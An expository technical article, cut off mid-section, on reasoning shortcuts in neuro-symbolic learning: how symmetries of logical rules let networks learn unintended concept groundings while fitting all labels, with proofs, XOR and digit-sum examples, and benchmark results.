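# How symmetries of logical rules leave the meaning of learned concepts ambiguous

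## Learning concepts from labels and rules alone

A neuro-symbolic predictor is a machine-learning system with two parts. A neural network takes raw input, usually an image, and estimates properties that a person could name, such as that a digit is a 4 or a light is red. Fixed logical or arithmetic rules, which people write before training, then turn those properties into an answer. This design is attractive because the answer must follow the rules and a person can trace it back through steps with readable names.

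Developers mostly train such systems on the answers alone, but many sets of rules give the same answers when two properties are swapped. Such a swap is a symmetry of the rules, meaning an invertible relabelling of the properties that leaves every answer unchanged. When the rules have symmetries, a network can get every training answer right while its output named "red light" tracks something else.

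### From image to label

In a simplified driving task, the input is a dashcam photograph and the answer, or label, is "stop" or "go". The network predicts three concepts from the photograph, which are human-readable properties that the rules use to determine the label: green light, red light and pedestrian. Each concept here fills one position, a slot in the input to the rules, with one of two values, present or absent. The values of all positions for a single photograph form a concept vector. The rule set, which many papers call the "knowledge base", contains one rule: stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian.

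*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses this task as a running example. Suppose that for some photograph the network outputs a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light, and treats the three as independent. Multiplying gives a probability for each of the eight possible concept vectors. Under the rule, the six vectors that contain a red light or a pedestrian lead to "stop" and the other two to "go", so the probability of "stop" is the sum of those six probabilities. A red light without a pedestrian contributes 0.72, both together 0.18, and a pedestrian alone 0.02, for a total of 0.92 regardless of the probability of a green light.

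In general, with *x* for the image, *y* for a label and *c* for a concept vector,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \in S_y} p(c \mid x)$$

where $S_y$ is the solution set of the label, meaning all concept vectors from which the rules derive *y*. (If a rule set allows several labels for one concept vector, the formula needs a normalising factor as well. In the driving task each concept vector leads to exactly one label.)

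Training adjusts the network to maximize the average logarithm of this probability over a collection of images with their correct labels. The collection doesn't include the concepts, because having people annotate every one of them is expensive. The likelihood reaches its maximum if and only if, for every training image, all the probability lies inside the solution set of the correct label. How the probability is spread within that set doesn't affect the likelihood. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) proved this for DeepProbLog, a 2018 system that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic and computes the sum above exactly.

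A photograph shows a pedestrian and no traffic light. One network assigns probability 1 to "pedestrian" and 0 to "red light", while another assigns the reverse. Both give "stop" a probability of 1 and have zero loss on this example, so it provides no training signal to change either network.

Besides DeepProbLog, there are several other designs. The Semantic Loss uses the rules as a penalty during training, Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth, and abductive learning works backwards from the correct label to a nearby concept vector and uses it as a training target. These methods differ in speed and in how they handle uncertain concepts. But Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out that once the network puts all its probability on a single concept vector, they all treat it as ordinary logic would. A network that is confidently wrong about concepts but right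 about labels therefore fits the training data under any of these methods.

### Grounding, and the shortcut

A grounding is the system-wide map from what is in the input to the concept values the network outputs. The intended grounding gives every concept its human meaning.

The word "grounding" comes from the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. He asked how the symbols inside an AI system can have meaning in themselves, and not only the meaning that people read into them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) recounts his example of a reader who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary, which explains each word with more Chinese. Harnad hoped that a hybrid of symbolic and neural methods would offer a way out. A neuro-symbolic predictor is such a hybrid and does tie symbols to images, but it may tie them to the wrong things.

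A reasoning shortcut is an unintended grounding that still yields the right labels on the training data. In the standard example, a self-driving car's network reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian on the road. The car still stops correctly as long as pedestrians and red lights are interchangeable reasons to stop under the rule.

Researchers encountered the effect in papers from 2018, 2020 and 2021, before Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues named it in 2023 while studying systems that learn one task after another. In their example, a model must say whether two objects have the same colour. The first task contains only grey and red objects, and the second only green and blue ones. The model can score well on both tasks while representing the four colours with only two concepts, but it will fail when a later task pairs a grey object with a green one that shares its concept.

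Later that year, Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, formally defined a reasoning shortcut as a distribution over concepts that reaches the maximal likelihood on the training set but does not match the true concepts. More data of the same kind or longer training can repair an ordinary error, but neither helps with a shortcut because it already maximizes the training likelihood. They traced shortcuts to four factors: the structure of the rules, the training data, the training objective and the architecture of the network. A workshop paper from the same period, *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, by Marconato, Teso and Passerini, also credits work by Li and others in 2023. It describes the earlier view, which these results overturned, that the rules would ensure concept quality and that bad concepts were accidents of learning.

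*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a long introduction to the subject published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026, presents shortcuts as failures of symbol grounding. It bases this argument on the difference between a predicate's name and what the predicate refers to. Someone who writes a logic program to add two digits might define ten predicates for the left digit and ten for the right. In ordinary programming, these predicates do what their names suggest because the programmer defines them that way. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the programmer still picks the names, but training determines what they refer to. The network can use the "left" predicates for the right-hand digit and still get the sum right. Shortcuts are hard to notice in large part because readers of the program assume the predicates mean what their names suggest.

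### Where the harm comes from

A shortcut does no harm if only the label matters, because an affected predictor can be just as accurate as an unaffected one, and its answers obey the rules just as well. The shortcut becomes a problem when somebody uses the concepts for anything other than predicting the label.

One such use is applying the trained network to a new task. Marconato, Teso and colleagues imagine moving it into an autonomous ambulance, whose rules allow it to ignore red lights in an emergency. If the network reports pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on in an emergency even when people are in the road. The new rule is sensible, and the network has not changed since it passed its tests. Those tests missed the error because the old rules required stopping for both pedestrians and red lights.

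The system's explanations can also be wrong even when its decisions are right. If the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation would be a red light that is not there, and a person who checks only decisions would never find out. Formal verification has the same problem. Engineers try to prove statements such as "the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian", but if the statement relies on the network's own pedestrian concept, a successful proof applies to whatever that concept tracks, which may not be pedestrians.

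### Permutations, groups and orbits

A permutation of the colours red, yellow and blue sends each colour to one of the three and never sends two colours to the same one, so it can always be undone. There are six permutations. One changes nothing, three swap two colours, and two rotate all three (red to yellow, yellow to blue, blue to red, or the reverse).

A group is a collection of permutations that includes the one that changes nothing, the reverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in a row. All six permutations of red, yellow and blue form a group. So do "change nothing" and "swap red and yellow" on their own. If we add "swap yellow and blue" to those two, the three no longer form a group, because one swap followed by the other is a rotation, which isn't in the collection.

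The orbit of a colour is the set of colours that members of the group can turn it into. With all six permutations, the three colours form a single orbit. With only the red-yellow swap, there are two orbits, one with red and yellow and one with only blue. The size of a colour's orbit equals the size of the group divided by the number of members that leave that colour unchanged. In the full group, two of the six permutations leave red unchanged, the one that changes nothing and the one that swaps yellow and blue. Red's orbit therefore contains six divided by two, or three, colours.

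If a rule makes the label positive when two objects have the same colour, applying any of the six permutations of red, yellow and blue to both objects leaves the label unchanged. The labels therefore can't be used to tell which colour is which. If the label is instead positive when at least one object is blue, only the identity and the permutation that swaps red and yellow preserve every label. These permutations can confuse red with yellow, but they leave the meaning of blue unchanged.

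Relabellings that preserve the output form a group, since undoing one or applying two in a row also leaves every label unchanged. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) builds on this and identifies each set of confusable concepts with an orbit. A couple of months earlier, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) had proposed in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that shortcuts arise from symmetries in the constraints. Xu (2026) soon revised their definition in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* and asked how much of the ambiguity it covers. The question matters because a network can also merge red and yellow into one concept, which no permutation does.

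### The benchmark tasks, and what the training data contain

Xu, like Takemura and colleagues, tests ideas on tasks from rsbench. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) assembled this suite in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* because suitable data sets were scarce and scattered. The first four of its eight tasks use digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals.

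| Task | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| MNMath | Digits that stand in a system of equations | The result of each equation |
| MNAdd-Half | Two digits from 0 to 4, in selected combinations | Their sum |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | Two digits, both even or both odd | Their sum |
| MNLogic | A row of zeros and ones | Whether the bits satisfy a logical formula |
| Kand-Logic | Images of coloured geometric shapes | Whether the images fit a common pattern |
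| CLE4EVR | A rendered scene with several objects | Whether two objects share both colour and shape |
| BDD-OIA | Real dashcam photographs | Which driving actions are permissible |
| SDD-OIA | Synthetic traffic scenes | Which driving actions are permissible |

For every task except BDD-OIA, the suite includes a generator that lets researchers choose which combinations of concepts appear in training and in testing. The suite also scores concepts separately from labels, which makes shortcuts visible. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, for example, DeepProbLog reached an average F1 score (a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1) of 0.94 for the sums but 0.06 for the digits.

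Bortolotti and colleagues also ran a version of the ambulance scenario on SDD-OIA. DeepProbLog scored 0.80 on labels under the ordinary traffic rules and 0.62 under the emergency rules, and it scored 0.49 on the concepts. The thought experiment predicts a drop in label score, but this drop does not isolate the effect of shortcuts, because a model that scores 0.80 on its original task also makes ordinary mistakes.

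The MNAdd-EvenOdd result needs a different caution, because that task deliberately withholds many combinations of digits, and gaps in the data also create shortcuts. Marconato, Teso and colleagues give a small example in which a network trained on only two sums, 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, can read every 0 as 1, every 1 as 0 and every 2 as 1 and still get every answer right. That reading fails once the example 0 + 0 = 0 is added, so the shortcut came from the missing data rather than from the rule of addition.

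To keep the two causes apart, we assume from here on that the training data contain every combination of concepts and no wrong labels, unless a task explicitly departs from this. Marconato, Teso and Passerini make the same assumption in their workshop paper because shortcuts exist even in this ideal setting, and they show how to count them. For each true concept vector, the network can output any vector in the same solution set and still get the label right. The driving task allows six choices for each of the six "stop" vectors and two for each of the two "go" vectors, so 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 groundings get every label right, including the intended one. This count assumes that the network can treat each combination of lights and pedestrians as a separate case. Far fewer groundings are possible if it has to judge each concept on its own.

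## How a symmetry of the rules creates equally good groundings

In the driving task, a network gave a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, and the rule turned these numbers into a 0.92 probability of "stop". Suppose a second network always swaps the two numbers, so it gives a red light 0.2 and a pedestrian 0.9 for this photograph. The rule gives "go" exactly when neither is present. The probability of "go" is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 for the first network and 0.8 × 0.1 for the second. Both equal 0.08, which leaves 0.92 for "stop". The same happens for every photograph, and for every symmetry of every rule set.

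### The equal-loss proof

Let $\beta(c)$ be the label that the rules derive from the concept vector *c*. A symmetry $\sigma$ then satisfies $\beta(\sigma(c)) = \beta(c)$ for every *c*. Take any network, good or bad, and relabel its concepts with $\sigma$, so that whatever probability it gave to *c* now goes to $\sigma(c)$. The relabelled network gives *c* the probability $p(\sigma^{-1}(c) \mid x)$, where $\sigma^{-1}$ undoes $\sigma$. Its probability for the label *y* is

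$$\sum_{c \in S_y} p(\sigma^{-1}(c) \mid x) = \sum_{c' \in S_y} p(c' \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$$

The first step renames $\sigma^{-1}(c)$ as $c'$. This works because $\sigma$ shuffles the solution set $S_y$. It preserves the label, so every vector stays in the set, and it is invertible, so no two vectors are sent to the same vector. Both sums therefore contain the same terms in a different order. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* uses the same reordering to show that averaging a network's outputs over all symmetries leaves its label predictions unchanged.

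If every label keeps its probability for every image, the average log-likelihood and the loss also stay the same. This equality doesn't depend on how accurate the network is, so it holds throughout training. It also holds for each image separately, including images outside the training set.

A relabelling is a symmetry of the rules exactly when it maps each label's solution set onto itself. Xu gives this equivalent condition, which is often easier to check. For a yes/no label, checking one of the two sets is enough, because a relabelling that maps the set of "yes" vectors onto itself must do the same for the "no" vectors.

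With complete training data, the relabellings of the intended grounding that fit all the labels are exactly the symmetries of the rule set. Any other relabelling changes the label of at least one concept vector. Complete data contain an image with that vector, and a network that identifies the concepts in every image correctly will get this image's label wrong once we relabel its concepts.

### Rewiring the output layer

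In the common cases, the network can represent the relabelled concepts with a change to only its last layer. If it could not, the equal loss would matter little.

A digit classifier usually ends in one output unit per value. Unit *k* computes a score $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$ from the features *h* that the lower layers extract, and a softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities. If we swap the weights and biases of the units for 3 and 5, the network outputs 5 wherever it used to output 3, and 3 wherever it used to output 5, with the same probabilities. Rearranging the units' weights and biases can produce any other permutation of the values in the same way. In the driving task, swapping the "pedestrian" and "red light" output units produces the second network from the start of this section.

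A detector for a yes/no concept often has a single output unit, which computes a score *z* and outputs the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Negating the unit's weights and bias turns *z* into −*z* and the probability *p* into 1 − *p*, so the detector's yes and no outputs swap.

Neither operation adds a weight or makes one larger, so weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights that favours simpler networks, is the same before and after. The features are also identical, and only the concept names assigned to the outputs change. One therefore can't argue that the intended grounding is simpler for the network to learn than an alternative produced by a symmetry of this kind.

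The architecture limits which relabellings are available. If one network processes several images in turn, rewiring its last layer changes its output for all of them. Rewiring individual output units cannot make the value reported for one object depend on the value of another.

### Two bits and three bits

The smallest example uses handwritten zeros and ones. One shared detector reads two images, and the label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. If the detector gives the two images probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of being a 1, then

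$$p(y = 1) = p_1(1 - p_2) + (1 - p_1)p_2$$

Replacing each probability by one minus itself swaps the two terms, so their sum stays the same. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 give 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74. A detector that calls every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0 therefore fits the labels as well as a correct one. No other detector that assigns a fixed value to each kind of image fits them perfectly, because the only two left, "always 0" and "always 1", both predict that the bits always match.

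He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, use two-bit XOR as an example of an unlearnable task. They call a task learnable if, given enough labelled examples, minimizing the label error also brings the concept error towards zero. They assume that the network already groups images of the same value together, so training only has to settle which value each group gets. Under that assumption, they prove that a task is learnable if and only if exactly one assignment of values to groups satisfies the rules. XOR is unlearnable because two assignments satisfy its rules.

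With a third bit, the ambiguity disappears. The label is now 1 if the number of ones is odd. The bits 1, 0, 0 have the label 1, but their negations 0, 1, 1 have the label 0. To see that this is no accident, suppose that *n* bits contain *s* ones. After negation they contain *n* − *s*. The difference between the two counts is *n* − 2*s*, which is even exactly when *n* is even. Negating every bit therefore preserves the XOR of two, four or six bits, and reverses the XOR of three, five or seven. The same rule holds for uncertain predictions, because

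$$p(\text{odd}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - (1 - 2p_1)(1 - 2p_2)\cdots(1 - 2p_n)\bigr)$$

and negation flips the sign of each of the *n* factors.

For three bits, a detector that reads every bit as its opposite gets every label wrong, so training strongly penalizes it. Under He and Li's bound, if there are *B* combinations of concepts and each has probability at least $\kappa$, more than $\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln(B/\varepsilon)$ examples bring the concept error below $\varepsilon$ in a learnable task. With three random bits and a target error of 1%, *B* is 8 and $\kappa$ is 1/8, so 54 labelled triples are enough, whereas no number of labelled pairs is enough for two bits.

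This depends on all three positions sharing one detector. If each had its own, any two detectors could swap 0 and 1, and their errors would cancel.

### Four images and two sums

Takemura and colleagues introduce their theory with a small addition problem. A network must learn to read four images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require that its values for the images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and the same for 1 and 2. This problem does not meet our assumption of complete data, since a further example such as 0 + 0 = 0 would immediately identify the 0.

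They consider only one-to-one groundings, which never give two digits the same value. The image of 0 can have any of the four values, and this choice determines the value for the image of 3. The image of 1 can have either of the two remaining values, and the image of 2 gets the last one. That makes 4 × 2 = 8 valid groundings, seven of which are shortcuts.

| Values reported for the images of 0, 1, 2, 3 | Difference from the intended grounding |
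|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | None |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 1 and 2 swapped |
| 3, 1, 2, 0 | 0 and 3 swapped |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | Both of these swaps |
| 1, 0, 3, 2 | 0 and 1 swapped, and 2 and 3 swapped |
| 2, 3, 0, 1 | 0 and 2 swapped, and 1 and 3 swapped |
| 1, 3, 0, 2 | A cycle: 0 to 1, 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 0 |
| 2, 0, 3, 1 | The same cycle in reverse |

Two independent swaps, one within each sum, can produce only the top four rows. In the bottom four, the pairs {0, 3} and {1, 2} trade places, which is possible because both add up to 3. Takemura and colleagues explain all eight groundings by the two swaps, which leaves out this exchange between pairs.

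A single condition accounts for all eight. Each grounding in the table is a permutation $\sigma$ of the values 0 to 3, and the two sums require $\sigma(3) = 3 - \sigma(0)$ and $\sigma(2) = 3 - \sigma(1)$. Together these say that

$$\sigma(3 - v) = 3 - \sigma(v) \quad \text{for every value } v$$

since *v* = 0 and *v* = 3 both restate the first sum, and *v* = 1 and *v* = 2 the second. In words, it makes no difference whether we first subtract a value from 3 and then relabel it, or first relabel it and then subtract. Mathematicians say that $\sigma$ commutes with the map from *v* to 3 − *v*. The valid one-to-one groundings are exactly the relabellings that commute with this map.

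Placing 0, 1, 3 and 2 in that order around the corners of a square puts values that add up to 3 at opposite corners. A permutation of the corners is valid if it keeps opposite corners opposite. The permutations that do this are the square's four rotations and four reflections.

If two permutations commute with subtraction from 3, so does the result of applying one after the other, and so does the inverse of each. The eight permutations therefore form a group, and applying them to the intended grounding produces all eight valid groundings, which form a single orbit. This orbit contains every shortcut, although Takemura and colleagues distinguish this problem from cases in which one orbit does so.

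The same eight relabellings can arise even when no sums are missing. Suppose the network sees all sixteen pairs of digits, but each pair is labelled only by whether its digits add up to 3. The "yes" pairs are those of the form (*v*, 3 − *v*). A relabelling maps "yes" pairs to "yes" pairs exactly when it commutes with subtraction from 3, so the same eight groundings fit the complete data under this coarser label. Two-bit XOR has the same form. Its label is 1 exactly when the second bit equals one minus the first, and swapping 0 and 1 preserves this relation because negation commutes with itself.

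### Swaps are not enough

Four values have only 24 permutations, so one can check them all. Ten digits have 3,628,800, so it would be easier to check only the 45 swaps of two digits. Swapping two values in a grounding means replacing each one with the other wherever it appears in the grounding's output. A rule set has Takemura and colleagues' discrimination property if no such swap turns one valid grounding into another.

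They prove that when there are as many values as images to tell apart, the intended grounding can be uniquely valid only if swapping any two values breaks a rule. Suppose the intended grounding is the only valid one, and pick any two values. Because this grounding is one-to-one and the numbers are equal, each of the two values belongs to some image. Swapping them changes the network's output for both images, which gives a different grounding. That grounding must break a rule, since only the intended one is valid.

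In practice, one looks for a swap that preserves every rule, since a single one proves that the rules do not fix the meanings. In the four-image problem, swapping 1 and 2 preserves both sums, so the meanings are not fixed. The version of the benchmark task MNAdd-Half that Takemura and colleagues analyse has the rules 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Swapping 2 and 3 preserves the third sum but turns the fourth into 3 + 4, which is 7. Every other swap also breaks a rule, and the intended grounding is the only valid one-to-one grounding.

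Passing the test does not guarantee uniqueness, however. Takemura and colleagues show this with three images that should have the values 0, 1 and 2. The rules state that the second value is the successor of the first and the third is the successor of the second, counting modulo 3, so that 0 comes after 2. Three groundings satisfy them:

- 0, 1, 2 (the intended one)
- 1, 2, 0
- 2, 0, 1

The three values form a cycle, like hours on a clock face. Moving every value one place forward preserves their cyclic order. Swapping two values reverses that order and breaks the rules, whichever of the three valid groundings we start from. The rule set therefore has the discrimination property, but it still allows two shortcuts because its symmetry group consists of the identity and two rotations.

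In the successor problem, the rules link all three images in a chain, yet the ambiguity remains. Missing links between images therefore can't explain ambiguity in general, even though in the four-image problem no rule links the images of 0 and 3 to the images of 1 and 2. Takemura and colleagues leave open what combination of links and arithmetic would be enough to make the grounding unique.

A test of single swaps also fails to detect some relabellings other than rotations. With the digits 0 to 3 again, suppose the label is "yes" exactly when the second digit is 2 more than the first. The "yes" pairs are then (0, 2) and (1, 3). Swapping 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 together exchanges these two pairs, so it preserves every label. Either swap on its own turns (0, 2) into a pair with the wrong difference, and the other four possible swaps fail too. This double swap is the only symmetry besides the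 identity, so the rule set passes the test despite having a symmetry.

### What symmetry implies for the outcome of training

Since all groundings in an orbit have the same loss, the loss can't favour one of them. Which one a network ends up with must then depend on its random starting weights and on the random course of training. If both treat the relabelled output units alike, every grounding in the orbit is equally likely. This would put a ceiling on the chance of success:

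$$P(\text{intended grounding}) \le \frac{1}{\text{size of its orbit}}$$

This is a derivation, and there appears to be no published statement of it for groundings, although its parts are well established. It needs three assumptions:

1. Relabelled starting weights are exactly as probable as the original ones.
2. The optimiser commutes with the relabelling, so that updating relabelled weights gives the same result as relabelling updated weights.
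3. Nothing else in training distinguishes the values, such as a few concept labels or a network that somebody has already trained to name them.

Common ways of choosing starting weights satisfy the first assumption. They draw the weights of all output units independently from the same distribution, which is symmetric around zero, so exchanging two units or negating one doesn't change the probability of a draw. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves a general version for Gaussian starting weights.

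Relabelling only reorders or negates weights and leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient at the relabelled weights is the original gradient, reordered or negated in the same way. A step of gradient descent therefore preserves the correspondence between the original and relabelled weights. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also divides each weight's step by a measure of how large its recent gradients were. This measure moves with the weight when weights are reordered and stays the same when a weight is negated, so Adam preserves the correspondence too.

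Several papers have proved general theorems of this kind. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) proves that a step-by-step training procedure respects a group of transformations if its starting distribution and update rule both do. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) covers training with small random batches, Adam and a related optimiser for permutations and sign flips, the two operations that matter here. *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2023) also extends the result to random and adaptive training procedures. All three papers consider transformations of a network's input, such as permuting pixels, whereas relabelling concepts acts on its output units. The same reasoning applies because it uses only the effect on the weights.

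If two training runs use the same images in the same order, and the second starts from a relabelled copy of the first run's initial weights, the second network is still a relabelled copy of the first after each update. When the first run ends in some grounding, the second therefore ends in that grounding followed by the relabelling. The two starting points were equally probable, so the two outcomes are too. The same argument applies to every symmetry in the group, so all groundings in an orbit are equally probable. Their probabilities sum to at most 1, so the probability of the intended grounding is at most 1 divided by the number of groundings in its orbit.

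The intended grounding has a probability of at most 1/2 for two-bit XOR and at most 1/3 for the successor problem. For the four-image problem, the limit is 1/8 when the network gives each kind of image a value through a shared output layer. Some runs may end outside the orbit, for instance because the network merges two digits or never learns the task, and these runs lower the probability further.

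Two of the eight groundings in the table give the image of 0 its correct value, and the same is true of 1, 2 and 3. So if every run of the four-image problem ends in the orbit, the network reads a quarter of the digits correctly on average, the same as random guessing, even though it satisfies both sums every time.

The argument also holds for unbalanced data. Suppose that 90% of the bits in an XOR task are ones. A person who knew this could identify the images of ones because they form the larger group, but the label likelihood has no term that rewards a detector for reporting 1 more often, so the backwards detector remains as likely as the correct one. A penalty that compares the reported frequencies with the known frequencies would violate the third assumption, and so could break the tie.

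XOR also shows why random starting weights matter. If the weights and bias of the detector's output unit all start at zero, the detector outputs a probability of 1/2 for every image. Both factors $(1 - 2p_1)$ and $(1 - 2p_2)$ in the formula for the label are then zero, so a small change to either one alone has no effect. The gradient is therefore zero, and training never changes the weights. The network can only begin to learn if its starting weights already slightly favour one of the two groundings.

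He and Li come close to the equal-chance argument when they bound the average concept error of a network chosen arbitrarily from those with the lowest label error. Their bound is the share of values on which the valid groundings disagree. For two-bit XOR, the groundings disagree on both values, so the bound is 100% and rules nothing out. If both groundings are equally likely, the average is 50%, because half of the runs read every bit correctly and the other half read every bit wrongly. He and Li bound the average by the worst case and do not consider how likely training is to produce each grounding.

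*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* proves another closely related result, that the uniform distribution is the only distribution on an orbit that every symmetry leaves unchanged. The mathematics is the same as in the derivation above, but here the distribution describes how a single network should divide its confidence among confusable concepts for one image, rather than the outcomes of many training runs.

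The same paper reports an experiment in which a small network was trained with Adam to judge whether handwritten digits are odd or even, using only the XOR of the two answers for a pair of digits as the label. In 11 of 20 runs with different random seeds (55%), the network settled on the wrong convention, with an average confidence of 0.98. That agrees with the predicted rate of one half, but with only 20 runs, a true rate of 40% or 70% could easily have produced the same count.

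## Which relabellings count as symmetries

The XOR of three bits determines which images are zeros and which are ones only if one detector reads all three bits. If each bit has its own detector, the rule is the same, but the network can relabel the bits in more ways. The symmetries of a rule set therefore depend on which relabellings are considered.

### From one shared permutation to exchanged positions

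Suppose that the rules read *n* positions and that position *i* takes its values from a set $V_i$. A value relabelling $\sigma$ consists of one permutation $\sigma_i$ for each set $V_i$, and it changes a concept vector position by position:

$$\sigma(c_1, \dots, c_n) = (\sigma_1(c_1), \dots, \sigma_n(c_n))$$

The published definitions disagree about how much the permutations may vary between positions.

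The strictest definition requires the same permutation of values at every position, so all positions must share one set of values. Graph colouring is the standard example, and Walsh (2012) opens *Symmetry Breaking Constraints* with it. A proper colouring never gives neighbouring nodes the same colour, and permuting the colours across the whole graph produces another proper colouring. Takemura and colleagues use this definition, but also require that there are as many values as positions and that no two positions receive the same value. A single classifier that reads every position, such as one digit classifier for all the images in a sum, can produce exactly the relabellings that use one shared permutation, because permuting the outputs of its last layer affects every image in the same way.

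Scenes with several objects need separate sets of values for attributes such as colour and shape. Xu defines typed symmetry for this case, with one permutation for each type of attribute, shared by all positions of that type. The matching design has one classifier for colour and another for shape, and applies both to each object in turn. Such a network can swap red and blue for every object, but not for the first object only.

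Xu's main definition, "componentwise" symmetry, gives every position its own permutation. A network can carry out these relabellings if it has a separate classifier, or head, for each position. In the three-bit task, separate classifiers can flip any combination of bits, which makes eight relabellings. Four of them flip an even number of bits and so preserve the XOR. A shared classifier can only flip all three bits or none, and only flipping none preserves the XOR.

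All these definitions leave each value at its own position, so they exclude the standard example of a reasoning shortcut, in which a network reports pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. This confusion exchanges two positions, which no value relabelling can do. In the driving task, the only value symmetry besides the identity flips the green light, which the rule ignores. The confusion counts as a symmetry only if the definition also allows positions to be exchanged.

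Whether a network can exchange two positions depends on which parts of the input each position's output can use. In the driving task, one network computes both outputs from the same features, so swapping two output units is enough. For scenes with several objects, the network can make the exchange if its object slots are interchangeable, meaning that it finds the objects and assigns them to slots in no fixed order. If each slot always receives a fixed part of the image, the first slot never has access to the second object, so the exchange is impossible.

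| Permitted relabelling | Network that can carry it out |
|---|---|
| One value permutation for all positions | One classifier that reads every position |
| One value permutation for each type of attribute | One classifier for each attribute, shared by all objects |
| One value permutation for each position | A separate classifier for each position |
| Exchanges of positions as well | Interchangeable object slots, or outputs that read the same features |

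On a fixed set of solutions, each definition includes all the symmetries of the stricter ones above it, provided that the stricter one applies. More symmetries make the orbits larger, which reduces the unexplained share, the fraction of pairs of solutions that no symmetry relates. On the visual task Kandinsky, allowing exchanges of objects reduces this share from 82% to 45%. Xu uses the per-position definition by default because it allows the most symmetries of the value definitions and doesn't require sorting positions into types, but does not call it the only correct choice. For a network with shared classifiers, the per-position definition counts some pairs as explained by relabellings that the network can't carry out.

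### Groundings and concept vectors

Takemura and colleagues and Xu both write $\Phi_C$ for the set of solutions and Aut for its symmetry group, but the solutions in their main examples are different kinds of object. In the four-image problem, the solution (0, 2, 1, 3) is a grounding, which applies to the whole system. It means that the network reads every image of a 1 as 2 and every image of a 2 as 1. In a task with two coloured objects, the solution (red, red) is a concept vector describing what the network reports for one scene. The same formulas apply to both because both are lists of values that satisfy some constraints.

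Requiring that no value appears twice makes sense for groundings, because a network that tells digits apart must give different digits different names, but not for concept vectors, because two objects in a scene can have the same colour. Xu gives an example with two yes/no positions and the rule that they are not both 1. The solutions are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). If we keep only the solutions without repeated values, (0, 1) and (1, 0), then flipping both positions swaps them and looks like a symmetry. But the flip also turns (0, 0) into (1, 1), which breaks the rule.

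A system-wide symmetry $\sigma$ must preserve the label of every input when it relabels a grounding, so it satisfies the condition from the equal-loss proof, $\beta(\sigma(c)) = \beta(c)$ for every *c*. Takemura and colleagues require $\sigma$ to turn every valid grounding into a valid one. With complete data, the two conditions are equivalent, because only relabellings that satisfy the first keep the intended grounding valid.

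Relabelling within the solution set of one label is less demanding, since $\sigma$ only has to map $S_y$ onto itself for that particular *y*. Let *G* be the group of system-wide symmetries and $G_y$ the group of symmetries for the label *y*, with the same kinds of relabelling permitted in both. Xu proves that

$$G = \bigcap_y G_y$$

so the system-wide symmetries are exactly those that belong to the group of every label.

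The equal-loss proof already shows that a system-wide symmetry maps each solution set onto itself and so belongs to every $G_y$. Conversely, suppose that $\sigma$ belongs to every $G_y$. Any concept vector *c* lies in exactly one solution set, that of its label $\beta(c)$. Since $\sigma$ maps this set onto itself, $\sigma(c)$ has the same label as *c*. This holds for every *c*, so $\sigma$ is a system-wide symmetry.

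The two kinds of group can differ even in a tiny task, such as one where the label is the ordinary sum of two bits and each bit can have its own permutation.

| Sum | Solution set | Symmetries for this label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | Identity |
| 1 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | Identity, flip both bits |
| 2 | (1, 1) | Identity |

Flipping both bits preserves the sum 1 but exchanges the sums 0 and 2. The identity is the only relabelling in all three groups, so the rule has no other system-wide symmetry. If the label is just yes or no, the two kinds of group are the same, because a relabelling that preserves one of the two solution sets also preserves the other.

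The difference matters for training because the equal-loss proof reorders the terms of a sum over $S_y$, so a symmetry for one label leaves the loss unchanged only on images with that label. A network that flipped both bits everywhere would get every sum of 1 right and all other sums wrong. Such a symmetry can still describe an isolated mistake. If a network usually reads bits correctly but reports (1, 0) for one image pair that shows (0, 1), it gets the sum right, and the flip maps the true bits to its reading. Xu uses the per-label groups to classify individual errors like this one.

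### Two objects that must match

The CLE4EVR task from rsbench illustrates the definitions on a realistic rule. By default, each input shows two rendered objects, and each object has a colour (red or blue), a shape (cube, star or toroid), a material (rubber or metal) and one of three sizes. The label is "yes" if the objects have the same colour, shape and material, regardless of size.

Leaving size aside, a concept vector has six positions, three for each object. Each object has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible combinations of colour, shape and material, so there are 12 × 12 = 144 concept vectors. In a matching scene, the first object's attributes determine the second's, so 12 of the 144 are solutions for the label "yes".

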